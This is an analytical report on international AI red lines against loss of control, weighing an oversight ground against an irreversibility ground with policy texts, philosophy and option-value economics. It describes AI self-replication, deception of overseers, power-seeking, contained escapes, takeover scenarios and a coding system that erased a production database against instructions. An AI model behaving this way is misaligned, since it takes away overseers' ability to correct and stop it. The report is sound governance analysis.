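# Preserving human oversight or avoiding irreversible outcomes: two grounds for banning AI loss of control

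## The proposed bans and the two reasons given for them

An AI red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that applies whatever the benefits of allowing it. A speed limit, by contrast, accepts some accidents in exchange for faster travel. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have asked governments to agree on red lines internationally. Several of the proposed lines concern loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. These would ban self-replication (a system making working copies of itself), self-improvement without human permission, and deception of the people who oversee the system.

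Supporters give two reasons for these bans, often together. The first is that humans must keep oversight of AI, which means that accountable people must be able to know what a system is doing and stop or correct it in time. On this ground, a behaviour that takes this ability away should be banned whatever happens next. The second is that some outcomes are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them, or only at a cost or delay that makes undoing them pointless. This reason draws on the idea of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open when one may later learn which choice is better. For example, a company that delays publishing a model can still publish it next year, when it knows more, but it cannot take the model back once it is published.

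This report calls the appeal to oversight the oversight ground, and the appeal to outcomes that cannot be undone the irreversibility ground. The two usually lead to the same conclusion, which is probably why few of the people who draft red lines separate them. They lead to different ones if an AI system breaks out of its test environment and engineers recapture it by evening with no damage done, or if a fully informed board of directors approves a step that nobody can reverse.

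### Bans on uses and bans on behaviours

Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The campaign defines red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" too dangerous to permit in any circumstances. Uses and behaviours call for different sorts of law, because a ban on a use restricts what people may do with an AI system, while a ban on a behaviour restricts how developers may design it.

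An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, uses surveillance to illustrate the difference between a ban on use and a ban on behaviour. A ban on use allows an AI system to be capable of watching a public square but prohibits people from using it to do so. Under a ban on behaviour, an AI agent asked to look after a home's security must not track the neighbours' movements, even if the householder tells it to or tries to trick it past its safeguards. If the agent tracks them anyway, the developer is responsible for the offence.

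Rules on use and rules on behaviour are enforced differently. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, notes that rules on use, like most rules on human conduct, typically work by punishing violations afterwards, whereas rules on behaviour can also be design requirements that a developer must meet before release. The OECD.AI article compares such requirements to those for nuclear power, where an operator must prove that the probability of failure is extraordinarily low before starting a reactor, whether or not anyone yet knows how to build one that good. It says that many developers of today's language models probably could not give such a proof and would then have to change their methods. A strictly enforced red line on behaviour might therefore exclude many existing systems.

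Nearly all the loss-of-control bans are bans on behaviour, but some forbid an act and others forbid the ability to perform it. The World Economic Forum group lists as an example, without advocating it as regulation, the rule that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". A system breaks this rule only by copying itself. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted no system to be *able* to copy itself without permission, and a system can break that rule even while idle.

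### The wording of the clauses

The Beijing text, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, was issued in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. The scientists presented its red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

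There are five lines. Two of them, on weapons of mass destruction and on cyberattacks, concern particular kinds of damage. The remaining three concern control:

- *Replication and improvement.* A system must not have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists extended this to the creation of new systems that match or surpass the original.
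- *Power seeking.* A system must not act so as to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- *Deception.* A system must not have the ability to mislead "its designers or regulators" consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines.

Engineers copy models from one server to another every day, and the replication clause would still allow a system to copy itself with human approval and help. The power-seeking clause is vaguer because "unduly" implies that some increases in power are acceptable, and the scientists did not specify who decides which ones. The OECD.AI article uses this clause as its example of a line that needs more work, since it is unclear whether the clause covers giving a persuasive answer or gathering extra computing power for a harmless task set by a user. The article predicts less trouble with self-replication because it consists of identifiable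 actions.

The Beijing statement implies the irreversibility ground only when explaining why red lines are desirable. It never uses the word "irreversible", but its preamble warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", and an existential catastrophe is permanent by nature.

The Global Call followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. The examples of prohibitions are in the accompanying questions and answers, not in the call itself. The organisers add there that they do not campaign for any particular one and leave exact definitions to scientists and diplomats.

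Two of the examples bear on loss of control. One would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit this to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it differs from the IDAIS rule in that it omits "assistance", adds "significantly" and leaves out successor systems. A system that got permission once and then did all the copying on its own would satisfy the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* but break the IDAIS rule.

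The other example is the termination principle: no one should develop AI systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". The organisers take it from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society document that includes a duty to shut a system down once humans can no longer ensure meaningful control. The newer version moves this duty to the design stage. The principle is slightly odd because it requires that somebody can still switch the system off after losing meaningful control of it. Meaningful control must therefore involve more than an off switch, presumably the ability to understand and steer the system. Either ground could support the principle, since a working off switch preserves a last piece of human authority and is also a simple way to keep a bad situation from becoming permanent. However, the principle's wording refers only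 to control, and switching a system off does not repair what it has already done.

Elsewhere on the same site, the organisers describe the primary purpose of red lines as preventing "the most severe and potentially irreversible harms for humanity and global stability". In the signatories' comments, the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes", which is the idea behind option value.

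| Passage | Words about human approval or control | Words about irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, preamble | "loss of control" | none, though "existential" implies it |
| IDAIS, replication or improvement | "explicit human approval and assistance" | none |
| IDAIS, power seeking | none, though "unduly" implies a human judge | none |
| IDAIS, deception | "designers or regulators" | none |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, main text | "meaningful human control" | none, though a closing "window for meaningful intervention" implies it |
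| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, purpose | none | "potentially irreversible harms" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, self-replication | "explicit human authorization" | none |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, termination principle | "meaningful human control" | none |

Both documents cite irreversibility as a reason to have red lines, but define the lines themselves by human permission. This may be because permission is easier to check. The World Economic Forum group wants a red line to be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and universal. Whether somebody approved a copy is fairly clear, since an inspector can look it up, while judging whether the world can recover from that copy requires forecasting. The prospect of permanent harm is much more helpful in meeting the requirement that crossing the line be obviously unacceptable.

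The OECD.AI article combines the two grounds. It argues that fines and criminal penalties may address some harms, but "they cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible ...". This argument for prevention over punishment works only if the harm is both irreversible and a loss of control. Murder is irreversible, but the law still deters it with the threat of prison. After a brief loss of control, courts can still fine the developer. Punishment fails only where humans have permanently lost the power they would need to punish. That is a good reason to prevent a permanent loss of control in advance, but it is not by itself a reason to ban brief escapes.

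### Rival definitions of loss of control

Whether a brief escape counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). This wording sets no minimum duration, so operators who lose the ability to shut a model down, even for a day, have lost control of it in the Code's sense. The Code lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of such risks, much the same behaviours that the Beijing scientists wanted to forbid.

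The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by about thirty governments, defines loss of control more narrowly. Its 2025 edition reserved the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left unclear whether the term covers cases in which humans could regain control, but only with great difficulty and expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* resolves the ambiguity by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly.

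The Report's definition of loss of control comes very close to that of an irreversible outcome, since it describes control that cannot, or can hardly, be restored. The word "irreversible" in "irreversible loss of human control" is therefore redundant under the Report's definition, but it adds meaning under the Code's. Two officials could sign the same treaty against loss of control and agree to different bans if one used the Report's definition and the other used the Code's.

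Stix and colleagues describe a case that fits one definition but not the other. A coding system erased a company's entire production database although its instructions explicitly ruled out any changes. The case fits the Code's definition because the user had clearly failed to direct the system reliably. It does not fit the Report's 2025 definition, or the new one, because the system was easy to bring back under control.

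Other definitions fall on either side, or in between. A 2025 bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts it as loss of control when a system merely "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", a test that ordinary software faults might meet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, applies the term to a model that has strayed so far from its authorised limits that an operator can no longer prevent or constrain bad outcomes. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* also sets out a scale of severity, with "corrective measures ineffective" and few options for containment at the highest level. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, want "clear, operationalizable red lines" for the loss of control. Their glossary explains control as monitoring a system after its creation and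 intervening where needed, which is close to a definition of oversight.

The dispute over duration reflects a deeper disagreement about what is bad about losing control. According to Barrett and colleagues, the more common view is that losing control is a hazard, a dangerous state that may or may not lead to harm. They attribute to Gomez the view that losing control of an AI is a harm in itself, whatever the consequences. Someone who holds the hazard view will naturally ask how bad the consequences are and whether anyone can reverse them, while someone who holds Gomez's view has reason to object even to the afternoon's escape. However, the harm Barrett and colleagues report is psychological, which seems a weak basis for a treaty. Defenders of oversight need a better explanation of why oversight matters when nothing goes wrong.

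All these definitions also leave their scope open. The 2026 Report confines its discussion to *active* loss of control, in which a system's behaviour undermines human control. In *passive* loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control themselves. A ban on what AI systems do can address the active kind, but it does little about an institution that has stopped checking its AI systems.

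### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to bring order to the definitions of loss of control by looking at the scenarios researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction. They placed the 12 on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects, and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Interrupting it means both keeping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the harmful process it has already started.

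From this they derived three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but less than about $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage but can be contained, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as the extinction of humanity. In its summary of the work, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises legislators to distinguish the three, because treating them alike can cause overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for serious ones.

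The advice is sensible, and the vocabulary is useful for describing how bad an event was, but it is less useful for choosing between the two grounds. Persistence combines control of the system with the course of the harm, yet engineers may shut down a system in minutes while a virus it helped to design keeps spreading. Persistence also doesn't measure whether anyone can repair the damage. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing an interruption of the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up. Because they lacked separate data, they plotted severity and persistence using the same economic estimate, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. The graph therefore can't show a serious event that was easy to stop, or a small one that nobody could stop. Neither axis measures whether humans had agreed to what happened.

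### Four cases

A simpler scheme is to assess oversight and reversibility separately for any episode. Accountable people kept oversight if they could know what the system was doing and stop or correct it in time. The outcome was reversible if anyone could undo it.

| | Outcome recoverable | Outcome unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight kept** | A supervised system makes a mistake and its operators put it right. Neither ground supports a ban. | Informed people approve a step that nobody can undo. The irreversibility ground supports a ban; the oversight ground does not. |
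| **Oversight lost** | A system acts outside its authorised bounds and humans regain control before lasting harm: a contained escape. The oversight ground supports a ban; the irreversibility ground does not. | A system escapes for good, or does permanent harm before anyone can stop it. Both grounds support a ban. |

The two grounds lead to the same conclusion in the top left and bottom right cells and to different conclusions in the other two, both of which cover realistic cases. Apollo Research's example of the coding system is a contained escape if the company had a backup. Open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can copy and run it, can fall in the top right cell. Casper and Mindermann note that a model's risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" after such a release, but humans decide to release it, without any misconduct by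 the AI.

Formal approval alone does not put an episode in the top row. Managers who approve a system's request without understanding it, or because the system has misled them, do not know what it is doing and have lost oversight in the relevant sense. Both questions are also matters of degree, and people will disagree about when a recovery is too difficult to be worth attempting.

A ban has to apply beforehand, when nobody knows which cell an episode will end up in. Supporters of the irreversibility ground can therefore object even to an escape that was contained, because it might not have been. But their objection is to the chance of permanent harm, so it weakens as containment becomes more reliable. The oversight objection does not weaken in the same way, because a system that escapes its limits has already taken a decision away from humans, even if someone quickly takes it back.

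## The case from preserving human oversight

There are two reasons to object to an AI system's escape even if engineers contain it the same day. The first is instrumental. When people can see and correct what an AI system does, they can fix its mistakes, including ones nobody foresaw, and somebody remains answerable for them. The second is that people should not have to live under a power they did not authorise and cannot dismiss, even if it treats them well.

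Campaigners rarely say which reason they have in mind. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that the world's security arrangements assume that humans control the most dangerous weapons and make the final decision to take lives. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, would overturn that assumption. His concern could be fatal mistakes or who has the right to decide to kill. The difference matters because only the first concern depends much on how well human oversight works in practice.

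### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes between "oversight" and "control", which writers on AI policy often use interchangeably. It uses "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs, such as a programmed limit or an operator with a shutdown switch. It uses "oversight" for measures that either come after the event or belong to management and policy, including audits, incident reports and liability for harm. The paper draws on research about company boards, in which control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", while oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

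Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often detects them, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid them next time. Oversight can prevent a failure only with the help of control. For example, anomaly-detection software can alert a person to unusual behaviour, but that person can prevent a failure only if they have some means of intervening. Manheim and Homewood conclude that reviewing events afterwards is not enough to prevent loss of control.

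Human oversight in the broad sense includes both supervision and control. A regulator who reads perfect logs of a system she cannot stop has supervision without control. A car's automatic limits on fuel injection provide control, but they work too fast for anyone to supervise. People accept this because engineers understand the pump completely and can specify in advance everything it may do. Manheim and Homewood point out that setting limits in advance fails when the context changes or the range of possible actions is open. A general-purpose AI agent usually operates under such conditions, so someone has to keep supervising it.

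### Correcting errors that nobody predicted

*A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) quotes an early version of the instrumental argument, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960. Wiener warned that anyone who uses a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" must be very sure of having given it the right purpose. People who can interfere don't need to be so sure, because they can give the machine a roughly suitable purpose, watch what happens and adjust it. Nyholm also recounts the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that his food did too. If Midas had been able to cancel the wish at once, his mistake would have done little harm.

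This gives bans on loss of control an advantage over bans on particular harms. The scientists who met in Beijing had to think of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks before they could draw lines against them. A ban on behaviours that disable correction helps with any harm that people could notice and correct, even one nobody has thought of yet.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure of supervision when nothing better exists. Suppose that people monitor 90 percent of a system's actions, notice 80 percent of the errors among them and repair 70 percent of the errors they notice. They then correct about half of all errors, since 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 is 0.504. If any one rate falls to zero, so does the product. If a system copies itself to a computer that nobody monitors, coverage of that copy is zero. Successful deception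 reduces detection to zero, and remediation fails if nobody can shut the system down. Unlike an ordinary malfunction, which adds one more error for people to correct, these behaviours stop people from correcting errors at all.

However, the contained escape is harder to object to on instrumental grounds. If engineers noticed the escape and ended it, correction worked. A defender of the instrumental argument can reply that this type of behaviour is dangerous, as driving through a red light is dangerous even when the road is empty. But this objection to the escape weakens as containment becomes more reliable, just as the objection from irreversible harm does.

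Human intervention can also make things worse. Nyholm reports an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order and so stops abruptly in the middle of a highway when a passenger tells it to. If AI systems become more reliable than their supervisors, many interventions might be harmful in this way. The best reply is that somebody still has to establish that a system is that reliable, and notice if it stops being so. This supports keeping the ability to intervene while using it less often.

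The instrumental argument supports a strong presumption against loss of control, but an absolute red line needs further justification. Manheim and Homewood accept that some applications, such as a text-adventure game, arguably need neither oversight nor control because the risk is so small. And if the value of oversight depends on what it prevents, a large enough benefit could justify giving up some oversight.

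### Keeping someone answerable

Oversight also makes it easier to hold somebody responsible. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian. A safety driver was on board, but according to Nyholm she seems not to have had enough control to prevent the accident. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a harm has occurred but nobody controlled its cause well enough to be clearly responsible.

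Requiring human approval for each act of self-replication would narrow the gap, since investigators could ask the person who approved a copy what she knew and why she agreed. The law could also narrow it without any oversight, by making developers pay for any harm their systems cause. But a developer who pays for an escape that nobody understood has learned little about preventing the next one. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight can make accountability possible but does not guarantee it, and that an employee whose only job is to tick a box provides very little oversight or accountability.

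Miotti calls superintelligence "the ultimate principal-agent problem", the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf when you cannot fully observe what they do. The usual remedies include inspecting the agent's work and dismissing the agent if the work is poor. Dismissal is also central to the second argument for oversight, which applies even to an agent whose work is excellent.

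### A benign power that nobody can dismiss

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican theory of freedom, on which being free means not being dominated. As Luck (2024) explains the theory in *Freedom, AI and God*, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the person subjected to it has no control over it. A party that has this capacity dominates even if it never uses it. For example, a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull on the bridle at any moment.

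The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied this theory to AI. In Luck's reconstruction, Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people, because it could interfere in their lives whenever it chose and they could not stop it. The same is true of a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good. Citizens of a well-run state escape domination because the government has to justify its decisions to them and because, as a last resort, they can overthrow it. Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

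Perhaps developers could build an AI that was incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow questions whether such an AI would be a genuine agent. Luck seems right to answer that a decent person is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and is still an agent. A better, republican reply is that people would still have no say. If they cannot amend the system's idea of what is good for them, they must live with whatever its designers believed when they built it.

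Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument also applies to God. God, as philosophers usually conceive of him, is more powerful than any AI, and nobody could remove him from power. Anyone persuaded by Sparrow should therefore hope that God does not exist. Many people who value freedom hope that he does, so they must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests that being dominated by a friendly AI might not be so bad.

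A defender of red lines can answer that nobody decides whether God exists, whereas a company does decide whether to build a superintelligence. A builder who sets up a ruler over other people without asking them wrongs them, even if the ruler turns out to be kind. This answer is stronger than saying that God is good by definition while no developer can guarantee that an AI will be good, because Sparrow's argument is supposed to hold even with such a guarantee. It is also more useful for a treaty, which can place duties on developers.

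Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), helps to say what people would lose. He distinguishes power over others, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things oneself. Having power over people is not always wrong. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their benefit. He then describes three ways in which AI systems could disempower humans:

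- *Domination* is illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, for example by obtaining food and shelter or forming friendships.
- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Incapacitation is plainly harmful, so objecting to it doesn't require a theory of oversight. The other two could happen to people who live comfortably. Bales imagines AI systems that take over the galaxy's resources and leave humans with a flourishing Earth but no say in anything beyond it. He stays largely neutral on whether disempowerment is undesirable, and remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control.

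He observes that if humans already shared a society with AI systems that had moral status, it might be just for the systems to have most of the influence because of their numbers. It would not follow that humans should want such a society when deciding whether to create those systems, which is the decision that red lines concern.

The domination argument is weaker when applied to small escapes, because Sparrow and Bales are discussing AI systems of enormous power. Bales considers the case for expecting such power speculative. A coding agent that copies itself to a second server and is gone within hours has power over hardly anyone. The argument directly supports a ban on systems that people could never remove, but extending it to small escapes requires another premise.

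### Control over other agents

If holding uncontrolled power over others is wrong, perhaps humans should not hold it over AI systems either. Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom. Many philosophers consider self-control good in itself, and control over a tool is at least useful, but control over another person is bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. If AI systems were persons, or represented persons, it might be unsafe not to control them and wrong to do so. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be full moral persons. He is more concerned about what it symbolises to want complete control over a machine that looks and behaves like a human.

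According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), the philosopher Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want considerable but limited control over AI. Complete control would defeat much of the purpose of having a capable system. Considerable control is not always wrong, even over human beings. Employers and teachers exercise it within the limits of their roles. For example, a manager may check an employee's work but may not choose her religion.

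Human oversight fits this description fairly well. Nyholm lists five aspects of control: whether a thing follows one's wishes, and whether one understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. Oversight requires a reasonable amount of the last four, but nobody has to direct the system's every move.

If AI systems turned out to be persons, the comparison with employment would be less reassuring, because employees can resign and AI systems under human control could not. The republican argument would then also count against the humans who controlled them. Not building such systems would avoid the problem. Nyholm similarly thinks people should not create humanoid robots without a very strong reason. A ban on building systems that humans cannot control would protect people from domination without requiring them to hold that kind of power over anyone else.

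### Control of the machine or of human affairs

Chin and colleagues object that most discussions of loss of control focus on controlling the AI system, when people care about controlling their own affairs. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. By this definition, people could control an AI system and still lack control of their own affairs, because achieving their goals may depend on other things too.

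On this definition, humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention research journals swamped with fake submissions. Such a journal may be unable to do its job even though no AI system has escaped or disobeyed anyone. They also point out that control exists at different levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A laboratory could lose control of a test agent for an afternoon and still control its research. The oversight ground therefore seems to prohibit some episodes that hardly matter but not some that do.

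The second half of this criticism is correct. A ban on self-replication would do nothing for the journal. But human control of human affairs would be very hard to use as a test in a treaty. Chin and colleagues deliberately let context determine what "plausibly" and "reliably" mean. An inspector can look for an unapproved copy of a model, but could hardly establish whether humanity can still set and achieve its goals.

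Chin and colleagues' definition also supports the republican argument. It does not count people as controlling outcomes that would happen anyway, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Likewise, if a benign AI provided everything people wanted without their doing anything, they would not be in control of their own welfare. The definition also requires that people be able to change their goals later, which would be difficult if a system that nobody could stop was still pursuing the old ones.

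### Acting without authorisation

In its strongest form, the oversight ground leads to the rule that an AI system must not copy itself, improve itself or act in similar ways unless accountable people have authorised it. Acting without authorisation is itself the wrong, so a breach counts even if it does no harm. A bank clerk who borrows from the till without permission and returns all the money the same afternoon has still broken the bank's trust, although the bank has lost nothing and might reasonably punish her less than a thief.

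The clerk example also supplies the extra premise that the domination argument needs for small escapes. For two hours the bank's money was safe only because she chose to return it. People's safety similarly depends on what an AI agent happens to do while it is outside its authorised bounds. This is a brief, local version of the situation that republicans object to. How seriously to take it is a matter of judgement, and someone who cares only about results will not be persuaded by it.

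Nyholm offers another explanation of what is wrong with a harmless breach. When an organisation acts through an AI system, its control over the system can count as a form of self-control, and losing that control is a little like drinking too much and then losing control of a car. This explains why people might think less of a developer whose agent escaped. It is a weaker reason for an international ban, because governments do not normally use treaties to prohibit vices such as a lack of self-control.

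Authorisation changes whether an act is wrong, even if everything else stays the same. If the bank had agreed to lend the money, the clerk could have taken the same coins from the till without doing anything wrong. The same goes for copying a model to a new server. Because the rule ignores consequences, it forbids some harmless acts and permits a harmful one if the right people understood what they were agreeing to.

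The two arguments for oversight differ on who should do the overseeing. For correcting errors, any competent and attentive person is enough, and the developer's own engineer may be the best choice. The republican argument is more demanding because it requires that the people subject to a power be able to control it. Suppose a company's managers approve a system's plan to build a far more capable successor. Their approval could satisfy the requirement of "explicit human authorization" in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, but it gives no say to anyone outside the company. Bales notes that a group of humans could use AI to seize power over everyone else, and such a group would presumably approve each step.

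An engineer's approval is enough for a test copy of an AI system that stays inside the laboratory. For a step that could give a system power over the public, a republican should require approval from a body that the public can challenge and replace, such as a regulator answerable to an elected government. Even that body could not legitimately approve permanent rule by an AI, because nobody could withdraw the approval.

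### Fundamental rights as a starting point

In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) instead consider the protection of fundamental rights "a good starting point for AI prohibitions". In 2019 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, called for a ban on AI systems that fail to comply with international human rights norms. According to Randolph and Rotenberg, her call influenced UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. The EU's AI Act forbids emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, among other practices. Basing prohibitions on human rights has a practical advantage, because governments already accept human rights law and courts apply it.

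Most of these prohibitions concern uses of AI by people who fully control it. A government that secretly scores its citizens may oversee its software perfectly, so the case against the practice has to rest on rights, where it is strong, rather than on oversight. The oversight ground does support a strong objection to an agent that copies itself to a spare server and touches nobody's data. A rights-based objection is difficult to make there because it is hard to name a person whose rights the agent has violated.

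Rights could support more of the case for human oversight if they included a right to share in collective decisions. Nyholm cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who counts control over one's environment, including political participation, among the capabilities that are part of a dignified life. Disenfranchisement in Bales' sense would deprive everyone of that control. The republican argument could then become a claim about rights, at least for large and lasting losses of control. The instrumental argument is harder to restate as a claim about rights, because the ability to correct unforeseen errors benefits everyone but is not owed to any particular person.

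Randolph and Rotenberg appeal to rights, but they also cite the termination duty in the Universal Guidelines for AI and compare AI prohibitions with ordinary product safety law. In 1988, for instance, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts after they had caused a few deaths. Because that ban responded to actual deaths, it is only a weak precedent for forbidding an AI escape that has hurt nobody.

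## The case from outcomes that cannot be undone

Regulators banned lawn darts only after people had died, but the ban still helped because shops could stop selling the darts and families could throw them away. Much of safety law works this way, with regulators learning from an injury and then changing the rules for everyone else. The irreversibility ground concerns steps for which this method fails, because nobody can reverse them by the time anyone learns they were a mistake.

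Supporters of red lines often appeal to this idea without developing it. In the press release for the campaign's launch, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa speaks of "irreversible, borderless threats", and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, warns of "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity". Economists have worked out more precisely when and why irreversibility matters.

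### A higher bar for irreversible steps

The economic argument began with Arrow and Fisher (1974), who asked in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* how authorities should choose between preserving wild land and developing it when they do not yet know what either is worth. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a redwood forest, which the authorities can keep for recreation or open to loggers. If they keep the forest, they can still cut it down when they learn that the timber is worth more. Once they have cut it down, they no longer have that choice, even if they learn that people would have preferred the forest. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should count the loss of that choice as a cost of logging.

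The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. When more information will arrive later, an irreversible step needs a stronger justification than a reversible step that looks equally good today. Sunstein quotes Fisher's later statement of the conditions. The decision-maker must be uncertain about the costs and benefits, have some prospect of learning more about them over time, and be unable to reverse at least one of the alternatives. The reversible alternatives then have extra value.

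The effect favours whichever course leaves people more choices once they know more, which is not always holding back. Because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long, people who worry about irreversible climate change usually want to "act, then learn", as Sunstein describes their attitude. He cites the American judge Richard Posner, who compared early cuts in emissions to buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later. With AI, the cautious course is usually to withhold permission.

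Economists call the extra value quasi-option value. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The name distinguishes it from option value, an older idea in environmental economics that concerns what people would pay to keep the chance of visiting a place they may never visit. Economists usually explain option value by people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value does not require that dislike, so even a government willing to take any fair bet should care about it.

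### The effect in numbers

Suppose a government must decide whether to permit a new class of AI system. Permitting it now yields an immediate benefit of 10 (all numbers here are illustrative). The system later proves safe with probability 0.8, which brings a further benefit of 50, or unsafe with probability 0.2, which causes a loss of 150 unless the government has withdrawn it.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
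|---|---|---|
| Permit now, irrevocably | 10 + (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 150) | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then permit | (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 150) | 10 |
| Wait, learn whether the system is safe, then decide | (0.8 × 50) + (0.2 × 0) | 40 |
| Permit now, with a withdrawal that always works | 10 + (0.8 × 50) + (0.2 × 0) | 50 |

A government should permit the system now if it expects to learn nothing by waiting, because waiting would only forfeit the first 10. If it expects to learn whether the system is safe, the value of waiting rises from 10 to 40, which is more than the 20 from permitting the system now, so it should wait. The increase of 30 is the quasi-option value.

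If the government will learn by waiting, it should permit the system irrevocably only if the immediate benefit is more than that 30, three times what it is in this example. The probability of safety must also be higher, above about 93 percent rather than the 70 percent that applies when the government will learn nothing.

If withdrawal always works, the government can permit the system no matter how likely it is to be unsafe. It gets the first 10 whether or not the system is safe, and it can withdraw the system if it turns out to be unsafe. This assumes that somebody detects the danger in time, which is less likely if the system hides what it is doing.

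*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of the information to the decision as a whole. Without any prospect of learning, the government would permit the system and expect 20, whereas with it the government waits and expects 40. The value of the information to the decision is therefore 20. The quasi-option value is 30, because the prospect of learning makes waiting worth 30 more.

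### When waiting loses its advantage

All of the 30 comes from learning. If nobody learns anything during the delay, the premium is zero and the government has given up the first benefit for nothing. Anyone who proposes to delay a technology on this ground, including by pausing AI development, should therefore be able to say what people will learn in the meantime and how.

The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever the authorities do with the land. A forester can study a forest without felling it, but it is less clear that anyone can learn how a new AI system will affect society without letting people use it.

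The effect does not always hold, even when learning is independent. Arrow and Fisher's result, like Henry's, covers all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the scale of the project. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that the effect can fail in other cases, and gave a condition that guarantees it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* presents results suggesting that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it fails if people are very reluctant to accept less at one time in exchange for more at another. This is probably because people who expect to make better decisions later also expect to be better off then, so if they want a steady standard of living, they will take more of the benefit now.

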